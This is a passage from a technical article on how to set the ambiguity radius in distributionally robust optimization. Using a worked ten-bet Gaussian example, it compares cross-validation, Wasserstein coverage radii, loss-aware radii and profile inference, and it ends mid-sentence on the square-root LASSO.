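# Choosing the radius in distributionally robust optimization: cross-validation versus theoretical guarantees

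## Distributionally robust optimization and its radius

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision whose cost depends on something random, when the probabilities are known only through data. Ordinary stochastic optimization picks the decision with the lowest expected cost under a single probability distribution. DRO considers a set of distributions near the data and picks the decision whose worst expected cost over that set is lowest. Researchers have applied it to inventory, portfolios and electricity scheduling. It is also closely related to regularization in machine learning, which adds a penalty to keep a fitted model simple.

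The radius ε defines how near is near enough, and the user has to choose it. One can use a theorem to pick ε large enough that some guarantee holds with, say, 95 percent probability. Or one can use cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that does best on data kept out of the fitting. The cross-validated radius is usually much smaller, and it often gives better results on fresh data from the same source. Whether that is enough reason to prefer it depends on whether the radius is meant to protect against noise in a finite sample or against a future that differs from the past.

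Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor, a merchant who must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. Early work followed Scarf in using the set of all distributions that match a given mean, variance or similar summary. Such sets have no radius, and they stay wide however much data is collected, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. In the 2010s researchers began instead to use sets of distributions within a chosen radius of the observed data.

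### A decision made from N samples

Write x for the decision, ξ for the random quantity (a vector with d coordinates) and h(x, ξ) for the cost. If the true distribution P were known, one would minimize the expected cost E_P[h(x, ξ)]. What one has is N independent samples ξ₁, …, ξ_N. The obvious substitute is to minimize the average cost on those samples,

(1/N) Σᵢ h(x, ξᵢ).

This is the sample average approximation (SAA), called empirical risk minimization in machine learning. It treats the empirical distribution P̂_N, which puts probability 1/N on each sample, as if it were the true distribution.

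The decision SAA selects looks better on its own data than it really is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each without bias, with an error whose standard deviation is one, and takes the option with the highest estimate. Because this choice favors options that were overestimated, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average error grows to 1.54.

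The same reasoning applies to SAA. Let x* be the truly best decision. SAA minimizes the sample average cost, so on any sample its decision has an average cost no higher than that of x*. The sample average for x* is an unbiased estimate of its true cost, because x* does not depend on the data. So the SAA minimum is, on average, at or below the true optimal cost, while the true cost of the SAA decision is never below it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion with Jensen's inequality.

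The following problem is simple enough to show all of this by hand. Let

h(x, ξ) = ‖x‖²/2 − ⟨x, ξ⟩,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x and ⟨x, ξ⟩ is the inner product. One can think of x as a list of stakes in d bets. Each bet pays its stake times the matching coordinate of ξ, and the quadratic term is a charge for large stakes. Let ξ be Gaussian with mean μ and independent coordinates of variance one, and take d = 10, N = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 1. The expected cost of any x is then

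‖x‖²/2 − ⟨x, μ⟩ = ‖x − μ‖²/2 − ‖μ‖²/2.

In this ten-bet example, the best decision is x = μ, with an expected cost of −0.5. Any other decision x has an excess cost of exactly ‖x − μ‖²/2, so decisions closer to μ are better.

SAA replaces μ with the sample mean ξ̄, so its decision is x = ξ̄. Each coordinate of ξ̄ has variance 1/N, so the squared distance ‖ξ̄ − μ‖² averages d/N = 0.1. Its estimated cost, −‖ξ̄‖²/2, averages −0.55, while the true cost of its decision averages −0.45. The best achievable cost is −0.50.

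More data shrink this gap, which is d/N, but do much less to reduce how often it occurs. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of over-optimism does not vanish as N grows. In the ten-bet example, SAA underestimates the cost in about 82 percent of samples when N = 100, and this share falls only towards one half as N goes to infinity.

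The curse also arises in practice. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 recent *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and found that 53 had estimated those gains with a method the curse affects. They also simulated the matching of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment, and a standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Their case is harder than the ten bets because nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city, and splitting the data in two does not solve this problem. In the ten-bet example, ξ does not depend on the decision, so we can compute the cost of any x on any sample, and fresh samples give an unbiased estimate.

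### The ambiguity set

DRO replaces the single distribution P̂_N by an ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which the decision must hold up, and solves

min over x of max over Q in the set of E_Q[h(x, ξ)].

The usual set is a ball of all distributions Q within distance ε of P̂_N, and a larger ε means relying less on the data. With ε = 0 the ball contains only P̂_N, and the problem is SAA again. If ξ can take values only in a bounded region, a large enough Wasserstein ball (defined next) contains every distribution on that region, including those that put all the probability on one bad outcome. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes, DRO then becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome and ignores probabilities.

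The ball depends on the notion of distance, and two dominate the literature.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues use the picture of two piles of sand: the distance is the cheapest way of moving one pile into the shape of the other, where the cost of each grain is the distance it covers. Formally,

W(Q, Q′) = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖,

where the minimum runs over all joint distributions of ξ and ξ′ that have Q and Q′ as their marginals. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance; other versions raise the travel distance to a power p. Its unit is the unit of ξ. Moving every sample by 0.3 costs 0.3, and so does moving one percent of the probability by 30.

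A φ-divergence measures how strongly one distribution reweights another. If Q gives weight qᵢ to the i-th sample in place of 1/N, its φ-divergence from the data is

(1/N) Σᵢ φ(N qᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the standard choices: φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence.

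For these two choices, any Q that gives probability to a point outside the sample is infinitely far from the data, so the ball holds only reweightings of the N points already seen. If ξ varies continuously, as in the ten-bet example, the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, make this a main argument for the Wasserstein ball, which contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) raises the same objection, that such divergence balls leave out too many relevant distributions. The objection is strong if the ball is meant to contain the true distribution, but much weaker if it is only meant to bound a cost, which divergence balls can do at suitable radii.

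### What the radius does to the decision

The max over a ball of distributions looks forbidding, but for a large class of costs it collapses to a penalty. Suppose that the cost is convex in ξ, that ξ can range over the whole of d-dimensional space, and that the ball is a 1-Wasserstein ball. Then

worst-case cost = sample average + ε × steepness,

where the steepness is the largest slope of the cost as a function of ξ (its Lipschitz constant).

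The left side cannot be larger because, if a function never climbs faster than κ per unit of distance, moving probability by an average distance of ε raises its average by at most κε. To approach this bound, we can move a tiny fraction q of the probability a distance ε/q in the steepest direction, which keeps the average distance at ε. As q shrinks, that fraction moves further, a convex cost climbs at nearly its maximum slope for most of the distance, and the increase approaches κε. Kuhn and colleagues prove the identity along these lines.

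If ξ is restricted to a bounded region, the moved part cannot travel far enough, so the formula is only an upper bound, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show. For Wasserstein distances with p > 1, the corresponding bound is not tight even when the cost is convex, according to *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023).

In the ten-bet example the cost is linear in ξ with slope −x, so its steepness is ‖x‖. The robust problem becomes

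min over x of ‖x‖²/2 − ⟨x, ξ̄⟩ + ε‖x‖.

Fix the length t = ‖x‖ for a moment. Among all vectors of that length, the one that points along ξ̄ has the lowest cost, which is t²/2 − t(‖ξ̄‖ − ε). This is smallest at t = ‖ξ̄‖ − ε if that number is positive, and at t = 0 otherwise. So the robust decision, written x̂(ε), is the sample mean shortened by ε, and it is zero if ε exceeds the length of the sample mean:

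x̂(ε) = max(1 − ε/‖ξ̄‖, 0) · ξ̄.

The optimal value of the problem is −(‖ξ̄‖ − ε)²/2 when ε is below ‖ξ̄‖, and 0 above it.

The means of the distributions in the Wasserstein ball are exactly the points within ε of ξ̄. The robust decision is the point in this set closest to the origin, which corresponds to the least profitable set of bets that the ball allows. Some caution is reasonable, since ‖ξ̄‖² averages 1.1 while ‖μ‖² is 1.

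A χ²-ball penalizes the spread of the cost, whereas a Wasserstein ball penalizes its steepness. A duality formula in Kuhn and colleagues implies that the worst-case cost over a χ²-ball exceeds the sample average by at most √ε times the standard deviation of the cost over the data. The two penalties nearly coincide in the ten-bet example, because the coordinates of ξ have unit variance and the cost of x therefore has a standard deviation close to ‖x‖. A small χ²-ball thus shortens the sample mean by roughly √ε. But the two radii are on different scales, so a good value for one does not indicate a good value for the other.

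The identity also shows that the radius does not affect the decision in the newsvendor problem. The steepness of the newsvendor's cost, as a function of demand, is the same for every order quantity. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that the penalty is therefore constant, so every ε leads to the SAA decision. The radius still changes the worst-case cost.

### Cost, certificate and reliability

That split between the decision and the reported cost runs through the whole subject. Three quantities are in play, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn define them as follows:

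- The out-of-sample performance is E_P[h(x̂, ξ)], the expected cost of the chosen decision x̂ on new data from P.
- The certificate is the optimal value of the min-max problem, read as an upper bound on that expected cost.
- The reliability is the probability, over the random draw of the N samples, that the certificate really is an upper bound.

They describe the lowest out-of-sample cost as the ideal goal, but an unattainable one because nobody can compute it without knowing P. They instead pursue a low certificate with high reliability. Kuhn and colleagues find a similar division between fields. Statisticians tend to measure a decision's excess risk, or how far it falls short of the best decision. Operations researchers more often measure its out-of-sample disappointment, or how far its true cost exceeds its cost on the training data.

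A radius that does well on one of these targets can do badly on another, as the ten-bet example shows at its two extremes. With ε = 0, the decision is ξ̄, and its excess cost averages 0.05, a tenth of what the best decision earns. The certificate is −‖ξ̄‖²/2, which bounds the true cost only when ‖ξ̄ − μ‖² + ‖ξ̄‖² ≤ 1. The left side averages 1.2, and the condition holds in only about 18 percent of samples. With ε = 2, which is well above any plausible length of ξ̄, the decision is x = 0, meaning no bets are placed. The cost and the certificate are both 0, so the reliability is 100 percent, but the excess cost is 0.5, ten times the average at ε = 0.

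Between the extremes, the two targets respond differently to ε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a portfolio of ten assets, with 200 random training sets for each of three sample sizes. As ε grew, the out-of-sample cost fell to a minimum at some critical radius and then rose again, while the reliability never fell. The reliability rose steeply towards 1 near that critical radius, but they had no theoretical explanation for this coincidence.

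Cross-validation addresses the first target by estimating out-of-sample cost, but it does not check the certificate. The holdout method sets part of the sample aside, solves the robust problem on the rest for a list of candidate radii, and keeps the radius whose decision has the lowest average cost on the part set aside. K-fold cross-validation splits the sample into k parts, repeats the holdout method with each part in turn as the validation data, and combines the results. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn combine them by averaging the k selected radii.

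### Two gaps that a radius might cover

So far P has been both the distribution that produced the data and the one that the decision will meet. These need not be the same. Suppose that the decision meets a different distribution P′ in use. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

W(P̂_N, P′) ≤ W(P̂_N, P) + W(P, P′).

The first term on the right is sampling error, the distance between the empirical distribution of a finite sample and the distribution that generated it. The second is distribution shift, the distance between that generating distribution and the one under which the decision will be used.

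More data reduces sampling error but not distribution shift. In the ten-bet example, the sample mean misses μ by about √(d/N), which is 0.32 at N = 100 and 0.03 at N = 10,000. If the mean of ξ moves by a distance of 0.5 after the data are collected, the excess cost of the SAA decision, measured against the new optimum, averages 0.175 at N = 100 and about 0.126 at N = 10,000. More data from the old source cannot bring this average below 0.125.

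Most of the statistical theory of DRO is about sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius that falls to zero as N grows, and they prove that the robust decision then approaches the best decision under P. This is the right limit if the decision will be used under P. Kuhn and colleagues judge whether a radius is small by comparing it with the sampling noise in the average cost, which falls like N^(−1/2). If the radius falls faster than that, its effect disappears in the noise. Their guarantees apply to new samples from the distribution that produced the data, and their survey explicitly leaves out guarantees for a different target distribution.

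## Radii that cover the whole true distribution

The most direct way to justify a radius is to make the ball so large that it contains the true distribution P with a stated probability, say 95 percent. Such an ε is a coverage radius. The guarantee on the certificate then takes one line to prove. If P lies in the ball, then for every decision x

E_P[h(x, ξ)] ≤ max over Q in the ball of E_Q[h(x, ξ)],

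because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member of it. The robust decision x̂ minimizes the right-hand side, and the minimum is the certificate. So the certificate bounds the true cost of x̂ whenever the ball contains P, which happens in at least 95 percent of samples.

Coverage deals with the optimizer's curse because the inequality holds for all decisions at once. An ordinary confidence interval for the cost of a decision fixed in advance stops being valid when the same data are used to choose the decision. Whether the ball covers P depends only on the samples and P, so the guarantee holds however x is chosen afterwards. Coverage doesn't depend on the cost function either, so the same ball would work for the ten bets and any other problem with the same ξ.

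For a given sample, the smallest radius that covers P is the distance W(P̂_N, P) itself. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this distance in an ordinary application with a single data source. Learning it requires simulated problems with known distributions, repeated environments, or a measurable proxy. Without these, one needs a theorem that bounds the distance with high probability.

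### Balls that can contain the true distribution

A Kullback-Leibler ball that contains only reweightings of the samples cannot cover a continuous true distribution at any radius, so no such theorem can exist for it. Measuring the divergence in the other direction does not help. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe, every member of the ball must then give positive probability to each sample, and a distribution with a density gives none to any single point. In *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis (2020) mention one fix, which is to smooth the data first with a kernel density estimate so that the center of the ball also has a density.

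Divergence balls work much better when ξ can take only k known values. Let pⱼ be the true probability of the j-th value and p̂ⱼ its observed frequency. A classical result in statistics says that, for large N, the quantity

(2N/φ″(1)) · Σⱼ p̂ⱼ φ(pⱼ/p̂ⱼ)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. (There are k − 1 rather than k because the frequencies must sum to one.) In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues used this result to set the radius:

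ε = φ″(1)/(2N) × the (1 − β) quantile of that chi-squared distribution,

where β is the probability of failure one accepts. For the χ²-divergence φ″(1) = 2, and ε is just the quantile divided by N. With a six-sided die, 100 rolls and β = 0.05, the quantile is 11.07 and ε is 0.11.

The worst-case cost over a χ²-ball grows with √ε, so four times as much data halves the penalty for any k. The penalty still depends on dimension through k. If ξ has ten coordinates that each take two values, there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the quantile is about 1,100. At N = 100 the formula would give ε = 11, but this value would be meaningless because the approximation needs every outcome to appear several times, and 100 samples can include at most 100 different outcomes.

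### The concentration bound for Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein ball can contain continuous distributions, and the usual coverage radius for it rests on a theorem of Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. The version that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use needs a light-tail assumption: for some exponent a > 1,

E_P[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)] < ∞.

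Any distribution on a bounded region satisfies this. So does the Gaussian of the ten-bet example, with any a below 2. Distributions whose tails fall off like a power of ‖ξ‖ do not. Under the assumption, for d ≠ 2,

Prob(W(P, P̂_N) ≥ ε) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(d,2)) when ε ≤ 1,

and for ε > 1 the exponent of ε changes to a. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on d, on a and on the value of the expectation above.

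To get a radius, set the right-hand side equal to β and solve. Taking logarithms gives c₂ N ε^max(d,2) = log(c₁/β), and so

ε_N(β) = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(d,2)).

This holds once N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂. For smaller samples the radius is above one and the outer exponent is 1/a.

The confidence level appears inside a logarithm, so it has fairly little effect on the radius. The trouble with the formula is that, for d ≥ 3, the radius shrinks with the sample size N only like N^(−1/d).

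### How slowly the radius shrinks

Halving the radius at the same confidence takes 2^d times as many samples. At d = 2 the factor is four, or slightly more because Fournier and Guillin's bound has an extra logarithm in that dimension. At d = 10 it is 1,024, so someone with 100 observations would need 102,400.

No proof can improve this rate in general. Fournier and Guillin give the example of a uniform distribution on a cube. If the cube is divided into N equal cells, each with side proportional to N^(−1/d), and N samples are drawn, about 37 percent of the cells stay empty on average. The probability in an empty cell has to move out of it to reach a sample, and most of it has to move a distance comparable to the side of the cell. The Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions is therefore at least some constant times N^(−1/d).

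Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use an even larger radius to prove that the robust decision approaches the best one. They let β fall as N grows, fast enough that the failure probabilities have a finite sum, and suggest β = exp(−√N). Then log(1/β) is √N and the radius shrinks only like N^(−1/(2d)). At d = 10, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

The rate improves if the data have less freedom to vary than their number of coordinates suggests. If ξ takes only two values, the distance falls like N^(−1/2) in any dimension, as Fournier and Guillin note. More generally, Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026), in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*, replace d with the covering dimension of the set where the data lie, which describes how fast the number of small balls needed to cover that set grows as the balls shrink. Ten prices that move exactly with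 two underlying factors would count as roughly two-dimensional, but not if each price also had a little noise of its own.

Another approach is to assume more about P. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) admits only distributions that obey the same causal equations as the data, and reports a radius that shrinks at a rate independent of dimension. This helps when the equations are known or can be estimated well. But because the improvement comes from excluding other distributions in advance, the guarantee depends on the causal model being accurate.

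### The coverage radius for ten bets

None of this helps with the ten bets, because their Gaussian spreads over all ten dimensions. We can still work out how large their coverage radius must be without knowing c₁ or c₂.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recall Kantorovich and Rubinstein's result that the Wasserstein distance W(P, P̂_N) is the largest gap between E_P[f] and the sample average of f, over all functions f whose slope never exceeds one. Any single such f therefore gives a lower bound on the distance. One such f is the distance from ξ to the nearest of the N samples, which is zero at every sample and so has a sample average of zero. W(P, P̂_N) is therefore at least the mean of this f under P, which is the average distance from a fresh draw to the nearest sample. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, credits the same bound to Pagès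 and derives it by noting that transporting P onto the samples moves each bit of probability at least as far as the nearest sample.

For d = 10 and N = 100, this average distance to the nearest sample point is about 2.3, while two independent draws lie about 4.4 apart on average. The nearest point is still far away, even with 100 to choose from, because points in ten dimensions tend to lie far apart.

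So the distance from the data to P averages at least 2.3, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 across samples. A ball of radius 2 contains P in fewer than one percent of samples. The robust decision is zero when ε exceeds the length of the sample mean, which is about 1.05. Any radius that covers P with 95 percent probability therefore leads to placing no bets, with an excess cost of 0.5. SAA, which offers no guarantee, has an average excess cost of 0.05.

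Only an impractically large sample would fix this. By an asymptotic formula that Fournier quotes from Luschgy and Pagès, the nearest-sample distance in this example is about 3.68 × N^(−1/10). It falls to 1, the length of the best decision, at roughly N = 450,000, and a coverage radius could allow bets of any useful size only with more samples than that. With that many samples, SAA's excess cost would be about 0.00001.

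It is tempting to blame the 95 percent, but the confidence level accounts for very little of the radius. Junné (2026), in *Quantitative p-Wasserstein bounds for empirical measures on manifolds*, proves a bound for d ≥ 3 that separates the two contributions. Solved for the radius, it reads

ε = C N^(−1/d) + √(2 log(1/β)/(λN)),

where λ measures how tightly P is concentrated and equals one for a Gaussian with unit variance. The first term bounds the average distance between the data and P, and the second is the allowance for an unlucky sample. In the ten-bet example the allowance is 0.24 at 95 percent confidence and 0.37 at 99.9 percent. The average distance is at least 2.3 either way.

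In one dimension the allowance is the same, but the average distance is much smaller. With a single bet, a mean of 1 and 100 samples, W(P̂_N, P) averages about 0.13, so a radius of 0.37 covers P with at least 95 percent probability. The robust stake is then about 0.63, compared with the best stake of 1, and the excess cost is about 0.07. That is well above SAA's 0.005, but many people would accept it in exchange for a certificate that holds.

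### Why the formula overshoots

In the ten-bet example, even the smallest possible coverage radius is too large, and the formula gives a larger one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the resulting decisions over-conservative and give three reasons.

The constants are loose. c₁ and c₂ can be computed by following Fournier and Guillin's proof, but the resulting ball misses P far less often than the stated β. Fournier later looked for better explicit constants for the average distance. For a distribution inside a ball of diameter one in ten dimensions, his bound is 5.73 × N^(−1/10). Two distributions on such a ball are never more than one apart, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches about 38 million. By comparing with the nearest-sample bound, he estimates that his constants for the Euclidean distance in eight or more dimensions are at worst about 15 times too large, and he hopes this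 estimate is pessimistic.

The newer theorems do not improve on these numbers. Dedecker and colleagues write that they made no effort to optimize their constants and that finding the best ones may need different proof techniques. Junné shows that C exists and what it depends on, but gives no value for it. Sharper constants could not bring the radius for the ten bets below 2.3, because that figure depends only on the data and P.

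The formula also depends on N, β and the assumed tail of P rather than on the observed values, so two samples of equal size get the same radius even if one is tightly clustered and the other is widely scattered. Someone who does not know P must also guess the tail. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticizes theoretical radii in general for relying on quantities such as the diameter of the support or a lower bound on the density, which are conservative and which practitioners can rarely compute. Like Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, it reports that people tune the radius instead.

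The remaining reason is that the certificate can be valid even when the ball misses P. Coverage protects against estimation error in every function with slope at most one. In the ten-bet example, these include the distance to the nearest sample, which is zero at the 100 observed points and positive everywhere else, and is not a realistic cost. The cost of the ten bets is linear in ξ, so its expected value depends on P only through the mean μ. The certificate is therefore valid as soon as ε is at least the distance from ξ̄ to μ, which is typically about 0.32, roughly a seventh of the radius that coverage requires.

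## Radii that guarantee only the cost of the decision

As the ten bets show, a certificate can be valid even when P lies far outside the ball. The ball only needs to contain some distribution, however different from P in other ways, under which the decision costs at least as much as it does under P. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* distinguishes "covering" DRO, where the ball must contain P, from "empirical" DRO, where it only needs to bound the cost, and argues that covering P makes the ball larger than a cost bound requires. A radius chosen only to bound the cost is called a loss-aware radius.

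### One radius for every set of bets

In the ten-bet example we can work out such a radius exactly. The worst-case cost of stakes x over a Wasserstein ball exceeds their true cost by ε‖x‖ − ⟨x, ξ̄ − μ⟩, so it is a valid bound whenever

⟨x, ξ̄ − μ⟩ ≤ ε‖x‖.

The left side is largest, for a given length of x, when x points along the error ξ̄ − μ, and it then equals ‖x‖ · ‖ξ̄ − μ‖. So the bound holds for all x at once exactly when ε is at least ‖ξ̄ − μ‖. Each coordinate of the error is Gaussian with variance 1/N, so N‖ξ̄ − μ‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Its 95 percent quantile is 18.31, which gives

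ε = √(18.31/100) ≈ 0.43.

A ball of this radius almost never contains P, whose distance from the data averages at least 2.3. But in 95 percent of samples, the ball's worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost for every possible set of stakes, so it deals with the optimizer's curse just as a ball that contains P would.

For other sample sizes, the radius is √(18.31/N), so quadrupling N halves it. The radius still grows roughly like √d with the dimension d, because the chi-squared quantile grows roughly in proportion to d. But the exponent of N no longer depends on d, which was the dependence that made the coverage radius impractical.

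The saving depends on the cost being linear in ξ, and someone who changes the cost has to calculate the radius again.

### One degree of freedom instead of 49

φ-divergence balls allow the same reduction in radius. If ξ takes k known values, the coverage radius uses a chi-squared quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) tested how well that radius fits the cost of a single decision, using a newsvendor with a fixed order of 30 units and random demand with k possible values. He drew 30 observations, computed the interval from the lowest to the highest expected cost over the ball, and repeated this 1,000 times at a nominal confidence of 95 percent. The interval contained the true cost in 99.6 percent of runs with k = 5, and in practically all runs with k = 10 or more.

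Replacing the k − 1 degrees of freedom with one brought the figure to between 94 and 95.4 percent for every k. Lam's explanation is that the degrees of freedom count the quantities being estimated, which are k − 1 probabilities for a confidence region for the whole distribution but a single quantity for the cost of one decision.

The difference is large even for moderate k. Suppose that demand has 50 possible values. The 95 percent quantile is 66.3 with 49 degrees of freedom and 3.84 with one, so the ball is 17 times smaller. To see what this does to the cost, one can use an expansion that Lam proves for large N:

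worst-case cost ≈ sample average + √quantile × (standard deviation of the cost)/√N.

The last factor is the standard error of the average cost. The coverage radius adds 8.1 standard errors, and the one-degree radius adds 1.96, the usual half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval for a mean.

If ξ is continuous, Lam's ball cannot contain P, but his result for a fixed decision still holds asymptotically, provided that the samples are independent and the cost has a finite, nonzero variance. With continuous demand, the interval contained the true cost in 91.9 percent of runs at N = 20 and 94.5 percent at N = 50.

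However, the robust problem chooses its decision from the data rather than fixing it in advance. To get a bound that holds for all decisions at once, Lam replaces the chi-squared variable with the largest value of a random function over the decision set. At each decision x, this function is the square of a standard Gaussian variable, and its values at two decisions are related through the correlation between their costs. The resulting quantile is larger than 3.84 unless all the decisions are effectively the same.

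For the ten bets we can calculate it. The correlation between the costs of two sets of stakes is the cosine of the angle between them, so the largest value is the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in ten dimensions. That has ten degrees of freedom and a quantile of 18.31, as in the Wasserstein calculation. (Lam's assumptions exclude x = 0, where the cost has no variance, and the stakes must stay bounded.)

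His theorem also assumes that the family of cost functions is not too rich. It is sufficient that, for each ξ, the cost changes with x at a bounded rate, and that the bound has a finite second moment. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a counterexample in which the cost is continuous in both x and ξ, but a Kullback-Leibler ball gives no bound that holds for all decisions. This can happen with a cost such as sin(xξ), where x can be any whole number. For almost any finite sample, some x makes the cost close to −1 at every observed point, although its true average is near zero. Every reweighting of the sample then gives about −1, so no radius gives a valid bound. A coverage radius avoids this problem because it does not depend on the cost function.

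### The optimal cost and the cost of the chosen decision

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, use a chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom to build a confidence interval for the lowest expected cost that any decision could achieve under P. The upper end is the min-max value over a φ-divergence ball, and the lower end replaces the maximum over distributions with a minimum. If φ″(1) = 2, as it is for the χ²-divergence, a radius of 3.84/N gives an interval that contains the optimal cost with a probability that tends to exactly 95 percent as N grows. For the upper bound alone, a radius of 2.71/N is enough, because the full 5 percent chance of failure can be on one side.

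The theorem of Duchi and colleagues assumes independent samples, a closed and bounded decision set, a cost that has finite second moments and changes with x at a controlled rate, and a single best decision. If several decisions tie for best, the limiting probability depends on all of them and is hard to evaluate. The simple recipe for the radius also fails when the data are dependent over time, because the limit then involves correlations between successive observations. Duchi and colleagues handle these correlations by splitting the series into blocks.

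The optimal cost is lower than the true cost of the chosen decision, so an upper bound on the optimal cost may not bound the true cost. The gap between the two costs shrinks like 1/N, while the margin that the ball adds shrinks only like 1/√N, so the distinction disappears in large samples but matters at N = 100. In the ten-bet example, a χ²-ball with the 2.71 quantile behaves much like a Wasserstein ball of radius √(2.71/100) ≈ 0.16. At that radius, the certificate is above the optimal cost of −0.5 in about 89 percent of samples, but above the true cost of the chosen decision in only about 79 percent. With 10,000 samples and the matching radius of 0.016, the certificate is above the true cost of the chosen decision 94 percent of the time.

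What radius would make the certificate valid for the chosen decision at N = 100? The robust decision always points along ξ̄, so we need the earlier inequality in that one direction only:

⟨u, ξ̄ − μ⟩ ≤ ε, where u = ξ̄/‖ξ̄‖.

The left side averages about 0.087 because u comes from the same data and tends to align with the error, an instance of the optimizer's curse. If u were fixed in advance, the left side would be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and its 95 percent quantile would be 0.16.

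The error splits into a part along μ, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and a perpendicular part, whose squared length is 1/100 times a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom. Numerical integration over the two parts gives a 95 percent quantile of about 0.25.

The table compares these radii in the ten-bet example. The last column gives the average excess cost of the robust decision at each radius. SAA's average excess cost is 0.05.

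| What holds with 95 percent probability | Radius | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| The bound on the cost of stakes fixed before seeing the data | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| The bound on the cost of the robust decision | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| The bound on the cost of every set of stakes | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| The ball contains P | 2.3 or more | 0.50 |

At a radius of 0.43, the certificate is valid for the robust decision in more than 99.9 percent of samples, which is more than required. It is correspondingly loose, averaging −0.19 while the decision's true cost averages −0.40. At a radius of 0.25, the certificate averages −0.32 and the true cost −0.44.

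The drawback of the smaller radius is that it depends on μ. If every bet is worthless (μ = 0), the direction of ξ̄ is pure noise and the required radius rises to 0.43. If μ is much longer than the noise, the radius falls to 0.16. Someone who doesn't know μ can calculate the 0.43 from the variance alone but has to estimate the 0.25 from data.

### Profile inference

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, set the radius by asking whether the ball is compatible with the best decision. Let x* minimize the true expected cost, and suppose that the cost is convex and differentiable in x. Then x* is best under a distribution Q if the gradient of the cost with respect to x, evaluated at x*, averages zero under Q. P has this property, and so do many other distributions. The profile function measures how far the data are from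 the nearest distribution of this kind:

R_N(x) = min { W(Q, P̂_N) : E_Q[∇ₓ h(x, ξ)] = 0 }.

Blanchet and colleagues allow more general transport costs than the Wasserstein distance W written here.

Some distribution in the ball makes x* the best decision exactly when ε is at least R_N(x*). The smallest radius for which this holds with 95 percent probability is therefore the 95 percent quantile of R_N(x*). At that radius, the set of decisions that are best for some distribution in the ball is a 95 percent confidence region for x*, and it contains the robust decision.

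Because x* and the exact distribution of R_N(x*) are unknown, Blanchet and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of R_N(x*) as N grows and take the quantile from it. For a fixed dimension, the radius typically shrinks like N^(−1/2).

The ten bets show why. The gradient of the cost is x − ξ, which averages zero under Q exactly when Q has mean x. So R_N(μ) is the least distance the data must move to have mean μ. Shifting every sample by μ − ξ̄ moves the data a distance of ‖μ − ξ̄‖. No shorter distance is enough, because the mean cannot move further than the probability moves on average. The quantile is again 0.43.

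Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, show that for a linear cost such as a portfolio return, the penalty is still ε‖x‖ when the ball uses root-mean-square distance. The 0.43 is therefore the same for that ball.

Profile inference and the cost bound agree in this example because the mean determines both the best decision and the cost of every decision. In general, x* can be the best decision under a distribution that assigns it the wrong cost. In a linear regression, for instance, the right coefficients can be optimal under a distribution with too little noise. The profile quantile therefore mainly provides a guarantee about the decision, and bounding the cost requires a further argument.

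The method also gives a reading of a popular regression technique. The square-root LASSO chooses coefficients θ to minimize

√(average squared error) + λ‖θ‖₁,

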